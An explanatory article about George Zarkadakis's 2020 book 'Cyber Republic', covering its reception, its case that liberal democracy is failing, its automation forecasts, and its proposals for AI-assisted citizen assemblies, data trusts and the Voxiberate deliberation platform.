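# George Zarkadakis's "Cyber Republic" (2020): reinventing democracy with intelligent machines

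## The book, its author and how it was received

*Cyber Republic: Reinventing Democracy in the Age of Intelligent Machines* is a book by George Zarkadakis, a Greek-born science writer and management consultant with a doctorate in artificial intelligence. MIT Press published it in September 2020. Zarkadakis argues that liberal democracy, in which elected representatives govern within limits set by individual rights, courts and other checks on the majority, is losing its citizens' trust just as AI is starting to do much of their work. He argues that the same technology, with different owners and goals, could help repair liberal democracy. His proposed remedies include assemblies of ordinary people who deliberate with the help of AI, independent bodies that manage personal data, and businesses and communities that govern themselves through blockchains.

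### The author

Zarkadakis, born in 1964, wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in medicine at City University, London, but has spent much of his career explaining science to the public. According to the Atlantic Council's profile, *George Zarkadakis*, he founded the most successful popular science magazine in Southeast Europe and organised public events on science policy around the world. France gave him a knighthood for this work. He has also written novels, poetry and plays, and the World Economic Forum's *George Zarkadakis* mentions his interest in the border between science and the humanities.

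That interest runs through his earlier book on AI, *In Our Own Image* (2015), which traces the idea of artificial beings from ancient myth through *Frankenstein* to science-fiction films. It also covers the history of the technology, including cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. Zarkadakis argued there that the world was about to enter a fourth industrial revolution, driven by AI. *Cyber Republic* returns to both cybernetics and this revolution.

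Critics disagreed about how far to trust Zarkadakis in his earlier book, *In Our Own Image* (2016). The Publishers Weekly reviewer called it the most comprehensive history of AI for the digital age, and regretted only that it lacked non-Western perspectives, especially Japan's. The New York Journal of Books reviewer was much harsher, complaining that Zarkadakis repeatedly presented conjecture as fact, and that he predicted machines more intelligent and more moral than people without defining intelligence, consciousness or morality. The complaint also matters for *Cyber Republic*, because that book's case for new institutions relies on forecasts of what machines will soon be able to do.

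By 2020 Zarkadakis was leading the British consulting practice on the future of work at Willis Towers Watson, a risk-management and human-resources consultancy, and advising on how AI would affect business and society. Around the same time he was a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that now lists him as a former fellow.

Two personal experiences also lie behind the book. Kirkus Reviews (2020) reports that its opening pages tell how one of his businesses collapsed after the Greek government accepted the European Union's austerity terms, which Greek citizens had rejected. The second was his work in 2006 as a facilitator at Meeting of Minds, a European citizen assembly on brain science. The book describes this as his "Pauline conversion", according to Cosmic Log's *How technology can keep democracy from dying* (2020), an interview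 by the science journalist Alan Boyle.

### Publication and plan

*Cyber Republic* was published in hardcover and as an ebook on 22 September 2020. The hardcover had 176 pages and was priced at $26.95. A paperback followed in August 2021. The online magazine PopMatters published part of chapter 3, on work and automation.

Don Tapscott, a business writer who teaches at the business school INSEAD, wrote the foreword. London Futurists quoted an endorsement by Tapscott in *Reinventing democracy in the age of intelligent machines* (2020), which announced a talk by Zarkadakis. In the endorsement, Tapscott describes a "demand pull" from the political crisis and new requirements for government, and a "technology push" from intelligent machines. He says he hopes for a global discussion.

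The book has an introduction, ten chapters that fill 142 pages, and a four-page epilogue called "Using Cyber Republic". The first half starts with "Democracy versus Liberalism", followed by two chapters on AI and automation, "Machines That Think" and "A World without Work", and then "Machines at the Helm" and "A New World Order". The second half consists of "Citizen Assemblies", "AI for Good", "The Web of Everything", "Democratizing the AI Economy" and "Scaling a Polis" (a polis was a Greek city-state). The titles suggest that the first half is about what is going wrong and the second, roughly equal in length, is about what to do about it. The chapters on work and on citizen assemblies are the longest, at 18 pages each. Chapter 3 ends with the question of whether intelligent machines could run a government without civil servants or politicians. Chapter 4 discusses that question and the different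 ways in which democracies and authoritarian states are shaping AI.

Zarkadakis told Boyle that he had planned another chapter, about settlements in space governed by decentralised cooperatives using cryptocurrency technology. The publisher talked him out of it, and he posted the idea on his blog instead.

### The argument in outline

In a summary on his blog, Zarkadakis argues that nationalism, populism and mistrust of representative government are weakening liberal democracies from within, while new technologies (AI, big data, robotics, networked devices and blockchains) change how people work and who gets rich. Unlike earlier machines, which replaced manual labour, the new ones can also replace intellectual labour, and so widen the gap between their owners and people who live by a wage. Authoritarian governments, particularly China's, can use the same technologies for surveillance and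 central planning. Democracies therefore have to show that they can protect both rights and incomes better than their rivals. To do this, he argues, they need far more citizen participation in making policy, AI that serves human goals, and digital businesses that share their gains.

The blog summary presents all this as a programme for recovery from Covid-19. Zarkadakis probably wrote most of the book earlier, since Kirkus posted its review as early as 11 June 2020 and the review does not mention the pandemic.

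Three terms need defining first. A citizen assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen at random, who learn about an issue, discuss it with help from facilitators and make recommendations. A data trust is an independent body that manages people's data and must legally put their interests first. A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, is a record that many computers keep in matching copies so that no single party controls it.

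Zarkadakis boiled the book down to seven propositions, which the writer Pat Kane reproduced from the blog in *A bold vision to integrate our cyber-structures with new democratic innovations* (2020). In paraphrase, they are:

1. Societies should welcome the automation of work, on condition that they open the creation of wealth in the digital economy to everyone.
2. AI should go back to its origins in cybernetics, with less autonomy and a closer tie to human goals and human society.
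3. Citizen assemblies should become a new institution of liberal democracy, through which people take a more active part in local, national and international decisions.
4. Digital platforms should replace their dominant business model with one that uses distributed ledgers and crypto-economics (the design of incentives around digital tokens), so that more people benefit from the AI economy.
5. Property rights in data are the key to making the AI economy democratic.
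6. Democratic cities and countries should adopt data trusts, which would defend those property rights, protect civil liberties, pay citizens for the use of their data and still leave room for innovation in AI.
7. Web 3.0, the name for online services that run on blockchains and let users own a share of them, can put into practice the ideas of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom on the commons. A commons is a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules. Zarkadakis has the environment and the climate in mind, and also data and knowledge.

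Four of the propositions on the list concern who owns the digital economy and who profits from it, while only the one on citizen assemblies concerns how the public takes part in government. Zarkadakis evidently thinks that political reform would not last without economic reform, because people who lose their income to machines would have little reason to trust any assembly. A reader could accept the case for assemblies without accepting this claim. Economic reform is also possible without political reform, since a government could tax the profits of automation and pay the revenue out to citizens without creating any assemblies or data trusts.

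Zarkadakis wants data to be the citizen's property and also wants communities to manage it as a commons, and these aims are also in some tension. A property right normally lets each holder decide whether to sell and at what price, whereas in a commons the community makes the rules and a member cannot simply sell off a part. A data trust might reconcile the two if citizens kept their claim to payment and left decisions about use to the trust, but their property right would then be much weaker than a normal one.

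Most of these ideas were already circulating before 2020. *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance in biobanks?* recounts that a 2017 British government report, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, presented data trusts as a way of sharing data in the public interest. Citizen assemblies had been in use for longer. Some democratic theorists would replace legislatures with assemblies, according to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026), although nearly all real assemblies have had an advisory role in policymaking. Zarkadakis takes a more moderate position than these theorists, and told Boyle that he wanted a mixture of direct and representative democracy. The book's main additions are the combination of these ideas and the role it gives AI and blockchains in connecting them.

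### Reception

The main independent review came from Kirkus, an American magazine that reviews books before publication. Its anonymous reviewer called *Cyber Republic* "a worthy study" and a "clear-minded critique" of the present state of democracy, and treated it chiefly as an argument about who should govern. On this reading, democracy is in critical condition, technocrats refuse to give way, and the solution is a hybrid system in which local communities would make some decisions and AI might make others. Restored checks and balances would restrain both the tyranny of the majority and an entrenched political class. Local decisions become workable once citizens overcome "knowledge asymmetries", the gap between what experts and officials know about an issue and what ordinary people know.

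The reviewer found one passage provocative. In it, Zarkadakis suggests that an economy directed by AI might do better under communism than under capitalism, because citizens of communist states would have social protections when the machines took over, while workers elsewhere would face destitution. The reviewer did not object to this idea or to anything else in the book. The review was favourable about the political argument but did not assess the economic one, and it did not mention data trusts, blockchains or property rights in data.

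Kane came to the book through the London Futurists talk, held online on 5 December 2020, and wrote about it the next day. Kane's site had long covered both citizen assemblies and Ostrom, and in *A bold vision to integrate our cyber-structures with new democratic innovations* Kane welcomes seeing the two "completely integrated with new digital structures of democracy". Kane's one reservation is about the book's confrontational stance towards China. Kane was responding to the blog summary and the talk, so the praise is for the design as a whole, not for how well the book argues for it.

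Zarkadakis promoted the book widely in the autumn of 2020. He spoke online for Conway Hall's *Thinking On Sunday* (2020), a lecture series in London, on 29 November, and discussed his plan with Andrew Keen on the podcast Keen On, in *George Zarkadakis on the Fourth Industrial…*. Interviewers in this kind of conversation seldom test a proposal, but Boyle's co-host, the science-fiction author Dominica Phetteplace, asked whether an individual's data would fetch enough money to be worth selling. In reply, Zarkadakis cited American Airlines, which had put up its loyalty programme as collateral for a $5.5 billion federal loan in June 2020. The airline valued the programme, which he described as a database, at between $19.5 billion and $31.5 billion.

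Cosmic Log notes that the valuation is open to question. A larger problem with the answer is that Phetteplace had asked about the individual seller, while the figure is for one company's entire commercial programme. The example does not show how much of that sum any one passenger could have claimed, or whether it would amount to an income.

The Australian page for the paperback of *Cyber Republic* lists, among the praise for the book, a sentence about the author's "rare combination of literary know-how and scientific knowledge". That sentence comes from Publishers Weekly's January 2016 review of his earlier book, *In Our Own Image*.

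A limited search of the web, preprints and the medical database PubMed found no review in a scholarly journal and no paper that cites the book. The Illiberalism Studies Program, a research group on illiberal politics worldwide, listed the book in an online collection of resources in March 2021, and the Living Library, a digest on civic technology, posted a notice. Both reprinted the publisher's description without assessing the book. The book may still have had influence, because preprint servers and medical databases cover little political science, and a book for general readers may reach officials or company founders who never write papers.

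Zarkadakis himself has made the most visible later use of the book. By June 2021 he was chief technology officer of Cordial, a Web 3.0 marketplace for knowledge (Europaforum, 2021). The following year he was chief executive of Voxiberate, a company offering software for online deliberation. In *Using AI and cryptoeconomics to facilitate citizen deliberations at scale* (2022), his slides for a summer school at the Vienna University of Technology, he presented Voxiberate's product as the assembly process from *Cyber Republic*, so his statements about citizen assemblies from then on also concern something he sells.

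## Why the book says liberal democracy is failing

Zarkadakis argues that liberal democracy is failing for both political and economic reasons. He says it keeps citizens out of the decisions that shape their lives, and that intelligent machines will soon take over the work most of them do for a living.

### Citizens without a say

The book's political argument begins with the collapse of Zarkadakis's own business in Greece. Kirkus Reviews mentions a vote in which Greeks rejected austerity terms, very probably the referendum of 5 July 2015, though the review does not name it. The prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, asked voters whether they agreed to further austerity proposed by the European Union and other creditors, and 61.3% voted No, according to Antipode Online, the website of a journal of radical geography. The government then accepted harsh terms anyway.

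The story is ambiguous as evidence against representative government. Greeks did get a direct vote, but it failed to change the outcome, largely because the creditors controlled the money and did not answer to Greek voters. A citizen assembly would have had no more power over them. Tsipras also won another election that September, after giving way. The journalist Paul Mason, who observed Tsipras closely while making a documentary, argues in *The lessons of Greece's summer of tears* that leaving the euro would have been a disaster, and credits Greece's recovery partly to the deals Tsipras made after that election.

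Zarkadakis also claims that more than half the people in liberal democracies are disillusioned with their political system. According to two figures that Kirkus quotes from the book, 54% believe that their voice makes no difference to political decisions, and almost two in three say that the government fails to serve their interests. Both figures match Dalia Research's *Democracy Perception Index 2018* (2018), an online survey of 125,000 people in 50 countries, and probably come from it. Dalia asked people whether the voice of "people like you" matters in politics and whether their government acts in their interest, and counted those who answered "rarely" or "never". The book's wording is a little stronger than the survey's, since someone who answered "rarely" has not said that their voice never matters.

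| Countries, as rated by Freedom House | My voice rarely or never matters | My government rarely or never acts in my interest |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 54% | 64% |
| Partly free | 48% | 57% |
| Not free | 46% | 41% |

People in unfree countries were less dissatisfied on both counts. Only 15% of Saudis said their government rarely or never acted in their interest, compared with 69% of Danes and 70% of Swedes. Dalia cautions that people in democracies may simply be more critical, and that some respondents may not have felt comfortable criticizing their government. The figures are good evidence of discontent in democracies, but they do not show what causes it or whether more participation would cure it.

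The newest edition, from May 2026, does not directly update the two figures. The eight questions behind its country ranking cover elections, free speech, the rule of law and similar matters, not whether people feel heard. The polling company Nira Data surveyed more than 94,000 people in 98 countries, and over two-thirds said it was very important to have democracy in their country, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026). The most common answer about democracy's main purpose was improving living standards in 62% of the countries and freely choosing the government in only 10%. This gives some support to Zarkadakis's view that political reform needs economic reform alongside it. The results depend a great deal on the question asked. Sweden and Denmark, which had gloomy results in 2018, were among the five countries whose citizens rated their own democracy most highly.

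The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, asks about something closer to Zarkadakis's concern. OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that only 31% of people are confident that their political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does, while 52% are not. Yet 68% think that voting has a moderate or significant influence. Similarly, in an international survey from the year the book was published, Pew Research Center (2020) found that a median of 67% agreed that voting gives ordinary people some say. Many people evidently think elections are effective but still feel unheard, which is close to Zarkadakis's complaint. Switzerland, where citizens vote on policy several times a year, was the only country in the OECD survey where a majority (65%) felt they had a say. His theory would predict this result,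 although one country proves little.

Dissatisfaction can also fall quickly without any new institutions, because much of it seems to be with whoever is in power. Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026) reports that a median of 54% across 16 high-income countries were dissatisfied with their democracy, with Greece highest at 77%. But satisfaction in South Korea rose from 28% to 61% in a year, after one president was impeached and another was elected. In Japan it rose from 24% to 44% after a change of prime minister.

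Kirkus also quotes Zarkadakis's explanation for the discontent, that "liberal democracy abhors the direct involvement of citizens in government". This is too strong as a generalization, given Switzerland's direct democracy and the Greek referendum, but it fits the long periods between elections in most countries. Only 8% of people in the OECD survey had taken part in a public consultation in the past year, and only 32% thought a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in one. Zarkadakis proposes citizen assemblies as the remedy.

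Liberal democracy has lost ground since Zarkadakis wrote the book. The V-Dem Institute, which researches and rates political systems, reports in its *Democracy Report 2026* that the level of democracy for the average person in the world is back where it was in 1978. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and for the first time in over 50 years it does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. Zarkadakis was right to be alarmed, although the ratings do not show that excluding citizens caused the decline.

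### Platforms that profit from division

Zarkadakis blames digital platforms for some of the damage. MIT Press' *George Zarkadakis on Digital Liberalism*, the introduction to a podcast interview, describes a new class of super-rich entrepreneurs and warns of an economy in which capital wins and labour loses. Cosmic Log reports Zarkadakis's view that the algorithms used by Facebook and other social networks make polarisation profitable. "They just want to sell ads," he said of the algorithms, describing the harm as collateral damage.

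A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so its engineers build software that promotes whatever keeps them there, which is often angry political material. This can divide the public without anyone intending it. Zarkadakis proposes algorithms with different goals. Companies that depend on advertising have little reason to adopt them, which helps explain why he also wants to change who owns the data and who is paid for it. He gave Boyle no estimate of how much polarisation comes from algorithms and how much from politicians, broadcasters or economic hardship, so it is hard to tell how much difference better algorithms would make.

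### How software replaces workers

The economic argument depends on the distinction between digitization and digitalization. Digitization converts an object into digital form, such as by scanning a paper document, while digitalization redesigns a process so that software carries it out. In chapter 3, Zarkadakis gives the example of a clerk who reviews papers in binders, climbs three floors and waits outside her supervisor's door for approval. Once the papers are digital files, a program can handle the review and approval, and the clerk can work from anywhere or, in some cases, is no longer needed.

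Zarkadakis argues that machines can replace people without being able to do what people do. In an example he takes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a robot would struggle to take coins from a driver's outstretched hand on a windy day, but toll collectors can lose their jobs without any such robot. A transponder can identify each car, and a payment system can charge the driver's card. Because such automation depends on several separate inventions coming together, Zarkadakis calls digitalization "virtually impossible to predict".

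Each step of this kind also moves income from labour to capital. A hospital that uses software to read scans and manage records needs fewer staff, and more of its revenue goes to whoever owns the software. Zarkadakis imagines a future hospital made entirely of software. Earlier industrial revolutions destroyed jobs but also created new kinds of work to replace them. He fears that this time AI will do most of the new work as well. For example, ride-hailing apps created many low-paid driving jobs, but he expects self-driving cars to eliminate them.

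Zarkadakis argues that middle-wage jobs are already disappearing, leaving workers concentrated in high-skill, high-wage jobs and low-skill, low-wage ones, a pattern economists call "hollowing out". He cites an analysis by the news site Axios, which found that three-quarters of the US jobs created since the 2008–2009 financial crisis paid less than a middle-class income. He also cites Federal Reserve data showing that a quarter of manufacturing jobs had disappeared in two decades, and he takes this as a sign of what will happen in other industries.

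Zarkadakis does not want to stop any of this. Cheap goods, AI doctors and faster science could bring an age of abundance in which people hardly need to work. The danger is political, because governments and those who influence them most largely control how a society redistributes its wealth. If they fail to share the gains, people who depend on wages will fall into poverty, which he thinks would destroy the remaining trust in liberal democracy. He wants governments to manage the transition, and elsewhere in the book he proposes that people earn income from their data.

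The toll-collector example is hard to reconcile with the rest of this argument. If nobody can predict which inventions will combine to eliminate a job, the same is true of those that will combine to create one. Zarkadakis is cautious about predicting which jobs will disappear, but much bolder about new jobs when he suggests that AI will take most of them.

### What the forecasts measured

Zarkadakis wrongly says that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University predicted that the United States would lose 47% of its jobs by 2023. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine characteristics of each occupation, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. They used the model to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations.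 Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010.

Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, which affect whether an employer automates a job that a machine could do. They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Their 47% figure is an estimate of the share of jobs that technology might be able to do, but Zarkadakis turned it into a forecast of unemployment by a set date.

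Even as an estimate of what technology could do, it relies heavily on the first 70 labels. Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of these labels and tested it on the other half, where it did well. But this shows only that the model could reproduce their judgements, which may have been wrong. *Behind the headline number*, a later review of their method, finds several major problems, especially in the subjective way they labelled occupations as fully automatable.

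The paper also contradicts what the chapter says about hollowing out. Zarkadakis expects middle-wage jobs to keep disappearing, and at a faster rate. Frey and Osborne expected that trend to stop, because their model predicted that computers would mainly replace low-skill, low-wage workers in the near future.

Zarkadakis's figures on robots are closer to their source. He writes that one more robot per thousand workers reduces the share of the population in work by up to 0.34% and wages by up to 0.5%. These are the top of the ranges in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2017), which were 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages. The journal version (2020), published five months before the book, estimated 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* gives the employment effect as about 3.3 workers replaced nationally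 for each robot in manufacturing.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's study supports Zarkadakis's most important economic claim, that automation can lower wages as well as employment. But it covers industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, and software may have different effects. The study also separates the effect of robots from that of imports from China and Mexico, which Zarkadakis does not do when he uses the decline of manufacturing as a guide to automation elsewhere.

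US payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so employment did not collapse. Early evidence on generative AI is mixed. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale University, 2025) found no discernible disruption overall in the mix of occupations since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both results can be true, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labour market.

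These studies cover a period when AI could do very little paid work on its own. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and newer models have since scored many times higher. Like the 47% figure, the index measures what machines can do, not how many jobs are lost. Still, progress this fast makes Zarkadakis's concern about intellectual work look much more reasonable than his numbers did, and it makes employment data from 2025 a poor guide to how AI will affect jobs.

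### Government by machine and the contrast with China

Zarkadakis raises the possibility that if software can take over most office work, it might take over the work of government too. His reasons are that AI can automate many mental tasks cheaply and, he believes, has a "superhuman power" for prediction and strategic planning when it has enough data. His call for less autonomous AI suggests that he would let machines make only some of the decisions.

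Jason Anastasopoulos, who studies public administration at the University of Georgia, warns in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (*Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*) that replacing officials with AI can erode democratic legitimacy. He says it can also lead to "automated majoritarianism", in which a system handles average cases efficiently while minorities and people with unusual circumstances lose out. This would be an administrative version of the tyranny of the majority that Zarkadakis wants checks and balances to prevent.

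Zarkadakis suggests that an economy run by AI might do better under communism, which follows from his argument about labour and capital. Kirkus mentions the book's example of a leading bank that replaced 500 traders with computers and three members of staff. The bank's owners gain, and the traders have to find other work. If this happened across the whole economy, there would be little other work to find, and people would depend on whatever protection the state gave them, which is why Zarkadakis thinks citizens of communist states might fare better.

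This compares a communist state that keeps its promises with a democracy that does nothing. Many democracies already provide pensions, health care and unemployment benefits, and Zarkadakis calls on democratic governments to step in. State ownership of the machines would not guarantee a fair division either, because the officials who controlled the state would decide who got what. The comparison is more useful as a warning to democracies than as an argument for communism.

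China is Zarkadakis's main example of the authoritarian alternative, in which the state uses AI for central planning and surveillance. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), an American foundation that supports democracy abroad, also treats China as the leading case of what it calls data-driven authoritarianism. It describes automated systems that sort people into categories and give officials options for repression, although officials still make most decisions.

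It is less clear whether such systems make a regime more secure. In Review of Democracy's *How Helpful Are AI Tools for Autocrats?* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian discuss the dilemmas autocrats face when they use AI for repression. Anastasopoulos disputes the assumption that AI automatically strengthens authoritarian rule, partly because AI systems wrongly flag some people.

In *A bold vision to integrate our cyber-structures with new democratic innovations*, Kane objects to the rivalry itself, calling the antagonism towards China disappointing and citing the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's warning about "instrumentarian" tendencies in both West and East. Zuboff uses the word for power gained by recording people's behaviour to predict and steer it. Western technology companies do this too, so Kane would rather judge assemblies and the new digital structures on their own merits than as part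 of a clash of civilisations.

Zarkadakis's best answer is that he does not see surveillance as only a Chinese problem. In Literary Hub's *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution Result in Utopia, or Dystopia?*, he warns of "a dystopia of state and corporate surveillance", and his criticism of Facebook and his plans for data trusts target companies that operate in democracies. On this reading, the danger depends on who controls the data and for what purpose, and both democracies and authoritarian states could get that wrong. But the blog summary still says democracies should outperform their "authoritarian adversaries", and Kane is right that the reforms do not need an adversary, because if assemblies and data trusts would improve life in a democracy, they would do so whatever China did.

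## Citizen assemblies supported by artificial intelligence

Zarkadakis models his citizen assemblies on Meeting of Minds, the European project on brain science that converted him to the idea. He was its national facilitator for Greece in 2005 and 2006, and on his blog, Feline Quanta, he describes himself as the intermediary between the experts and the lay people. He was puzzled that most participants felt there was something wrong with altering the brain by chemical or electrical means, but very few objected to drugs that would make people more intelligent.

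### Meeting of Minds

The King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charity, led the project with museums, universities and other partners from nine countries. The organisers chose 14 people at random from each country while balancing age, gender and education. These 126 citizens had to agree on how Europe should handle new knowledge about the brain, including drugs that might boost intelligence and tests that might predict a young child's future abilities.

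National and European meetings alternated. Experts first produced a book on brain science, which the organisers condensed into a brochure for the citizens. At a European convention in June 2005, the citizens chose the themes to discuss. The national panels then examined these themes with help from experts, and each wrote a report. In January 2006 all the citizens met again, split into three groups of about 40 and drafted recommendations, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

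The citizens presented 37 recommendations to the European Parliament on 23 January. According to Times Higher Education's *People power calls for more research* (2006), they wanted to ban police from using brain imaging and asked the European Union to make neuroscience a priority in its next research programme.

*Meeting of Minds* (Goldschmidt and Renn, 2006), the project's external evaluation, drew on 27 interviews and observation of both conventions. It found the citizens competent, committed and able to form their own judgements after hearing from experts. The panel was too small to represent Europe statistically, but it included a wide range of experiences and opinions. The preparation was less balanced, because neuroscientists and other technical experts dominated it and few contributors came from ethics or philosophy.

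The evaluators' main criticisms were that citizens had too little time, faced too many rules and often did not understand how the process worked. The two-thirds rule caused frustration because the organisers dropped without further discussion any recommendation that fell short. Goldschmidt and Renn thought the rule favoured broad statements over pointed ones.

The worst conflict was over summaries. At the second convention, a team that most citizens never saw condensed the discussions into slides. Some citizens did not recognise their own statements, and nobody had told them the slides were only short versions. The organisers thought the exact wording was not important, but the citizens disagreed and eventually refused to accept the summaries. They then took control of the meeting and voted to continue. The evaluators thought the citizens worked faster and with more energy after that.

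Any effect on policy is hard to trace. The politicians at the presentation in Parliament read out prepared statements, and the citizens had no chance to question them. Eleven months later, Goldschmidt and Renn thought it was too early to look for direct influence. Rauws (2012), in *Meeting of Minds*, was more favourable, crediting the project with putting the subject on the political agenda and linking it to later EU work on responsible research and innovation. But Rauws had helped to run the project, named no recommendation that became law, and noted that few similar European projects had followed.

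Rauws put the budget at €2.5 million, or about €20,000 for each of the 126 participants. Participedia's *Meeting of Minds*, citing an EU database, gives a total of €1,360,352, or about €10,800 each. Working in nine countries and eight languages raised the cost, and the plenary sessions alone needed 48 translators. An assembly in a single city would probably be much cheaper per person. Rauws told reporters in 2006 that even an assembly of 5,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians would be manageable, because language was the real limit.

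### How the proposed assembly would work

The most detailed public account of Zarkadakis's own process is in Voxiberate's *A platform for citizen assemblies on Web3* (2022), a presentation by the company he led. It attributes the process to *Cyber Republic*, but some of the details may be later additions. Together with Voxiberate's *Citizen Assemblies for Democracy*, a request for funding, it describes these steps:

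1. The organiser selects citizens at random. Voxiberate planned to use AI to make the selection fair, but did not explain how.
2. The citizens learn about the issue. AI software gives each of them a personalised course, and they can also ask for sessions with human experts.
3. They discuss the issue in smaller groups. An algorithm replaces the central human facilitator and shows participants what other citizens think and feel.
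4. Software clusters similar comments and combines the groups' discussions for the whole assembly.
5. The assembly votes, and a blockchain or similar storage system keeps a record that others can check.
6. The assembly sends its recommendation to the organisation that set it up.

In a 2020 interview with Cosmic Log, Zarkadakis emphasised the learning step. He suggested that expert systems, programs that answer questions in a specialised field, could guide citizens through subjects such as climate change and health care. His example was IBM's Watson, which beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Citizens could consult such a system whenever they had a question, which would narrow the gap in knowledge between them and experts. Today's language models can do this much better than Watson could, although they still make mistakes that a layperson may not notice.

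By 2022 AI was also meant to process what the citizens said. This gives the software more power over the result. Citizens can check a doubtful answer about climate science with an expert, but they will find it harder to spot a poor summary of the assembly's discussions, because none of them has heard every group.

Voxiberate also aimed to distinguish consensus from popularity by comparing how clusters of like-minded participants voted on each comment. Suppose 70 of 100 participants belong to one cluster and 30 to another. If everyone in the larger cluster supports a comment and everyone in the smaller one rejects it, the comment wins 70% of the vote. A comment that 60% of each cluster supports wins only 60%, but it has broader agreement. Ranking comments by consensus would give minorities more influence, though the results would depend on how the software grouped participants.

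### AI with less autonomy

Zarkadakis's principle that AI should return to its cybernetic roots, with less autonomy, also applies to citizen assemblies. A thermostat is a simple cybernetic system that measures the temperature, compares it with the one a person has chosen, and turns the heating on or off.

In an assembly, citizens could set the question, and the software could draft a summary for them to correct until they are satisfied. A more autonomous system would decide which arguments mattered and show citizens the result.

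Whether a system keeps serving human goals depends on who chooses its goal and whether the people affected can change it. Feedback alone is not enough. The software that ranks posts on a social network constantly adjusts to people's clicks, yet Zarkadakis blames it for polarisation. Voxiberate's plan to replace the central facilitator with an algorithm would fit his principle if participants could overrule the algorithm, but the company's 2022 presentations do not describe how they could do so.

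### Advice or binding decisions

Zarkadakis wants assemblies to supplement elected government, and in Voxiberate's examples the assemblies only give advice. In one, a cooperative of food-delivery workers asks 300 randomly selected members whether part of everyone's income should go into a life insurance fund. The full membership then votes to support, amend or reject the proposal. In another, a city asks a jury of 20 citizens about its spending priorities and puts their recommendations to a wider vote. Neither example shows whether a parliament would have to accept a national assembly's recommendations.

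*Strengthening democracy through participatory and deliberative processes* (Papandreou, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, likewise treats deliberative bodies as a complement to representative institutions. Some citizen bodies have had more power. In DemocracyNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites a Michigan commission of 13 ordinary voters who drew the state's new electoral maps themselves.

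Making an assembly's decisions binding would stop politicians from ignoring them, but voters could not remove its members at the next election if those members decided badly. Voxiberate's wider vote is a reasonable compromise, although many voters would not have taken part in the learning and discussion that are supposed to make an assembly's judgement valuable.

### Voxiberate

Voxiberate had a core team of six and a working prototype by June 2022. Its presentation *A community engagement platform for democratic Web 3.0 governance* (March 2022) named two main markets, governments and other established organisations, and online communities that use blockchains. These communities include decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which make decisions and manage funds through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain. Voxiberate argued that DAO members debated on chat services such as Discord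 and Telegram, which were not designed for structured deliberation.

Participants would earn a digital token called Vox, with extra tokens for "good civic behaviour". In a city, they might exchange the tokens for a museum pass or a tax discount. Payment could help people who cannot afford to take part unpaid. Rewarding good behaviour is riskier, because somebody has to define what counts as good, and a city government might be tempted to reward citizens who agreed with it.

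Voxiberate asked for $50,000 from a fund connected with Cardano, a blockchain network. The money would have paid for three months' work, ending in a trial with one of Cardano's DAOs. The company planned to report how many members took part compared with other platforms, and to assess the quality of their comments. It also mentioned a partnership with the city of Miami, through which it planned to consult residents about the product. The fund's listing marks the request "not approved".

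Two web searches found no record of a later pilot or of the company closing. The rejection may have had little to do with the idea's merits. But without a trial, there is no direct evidence that Zarkadakis's process works as a whole, though other people's experiments offer evidence about parts of it.

### Experiments with AI in deliberation

The best-known experiment is about summaries. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their work on the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* reports 5,700 participants, all in the United Kingdom.

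Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political or social question. One language model drafted possible statements for the group, and another predicted how much each member would agree with them. The system used these predictions to choose a statement. The members then rated and criticised it, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes the finding that outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and perceived fairness. Pearce explains that the method appeals because a machine can take in everyone's opinion at once, whereas half the people in an ordinary meeting may never speak.

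This is good evidence that AI can write summaries that a group will accept, and language models have improved greatly since. But people can agree on a statement that would make poor policy. The comparison was also not very demanding, because the human mediators were participants given the task, not professional facilitators. Participants responded to the machine's statements without arguing directly with one another, so the experiment left out the discussion that Zarkadakis considers central to an assembly.

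James Fishkin of Stanford University and colleagues have studied software that helps moderate discussions between people. They argued in 2025 that it could increase the quantity and quality of deliberation. Such software is closer to what Zarkadakis has in mind, because the citizens still talk to each other.

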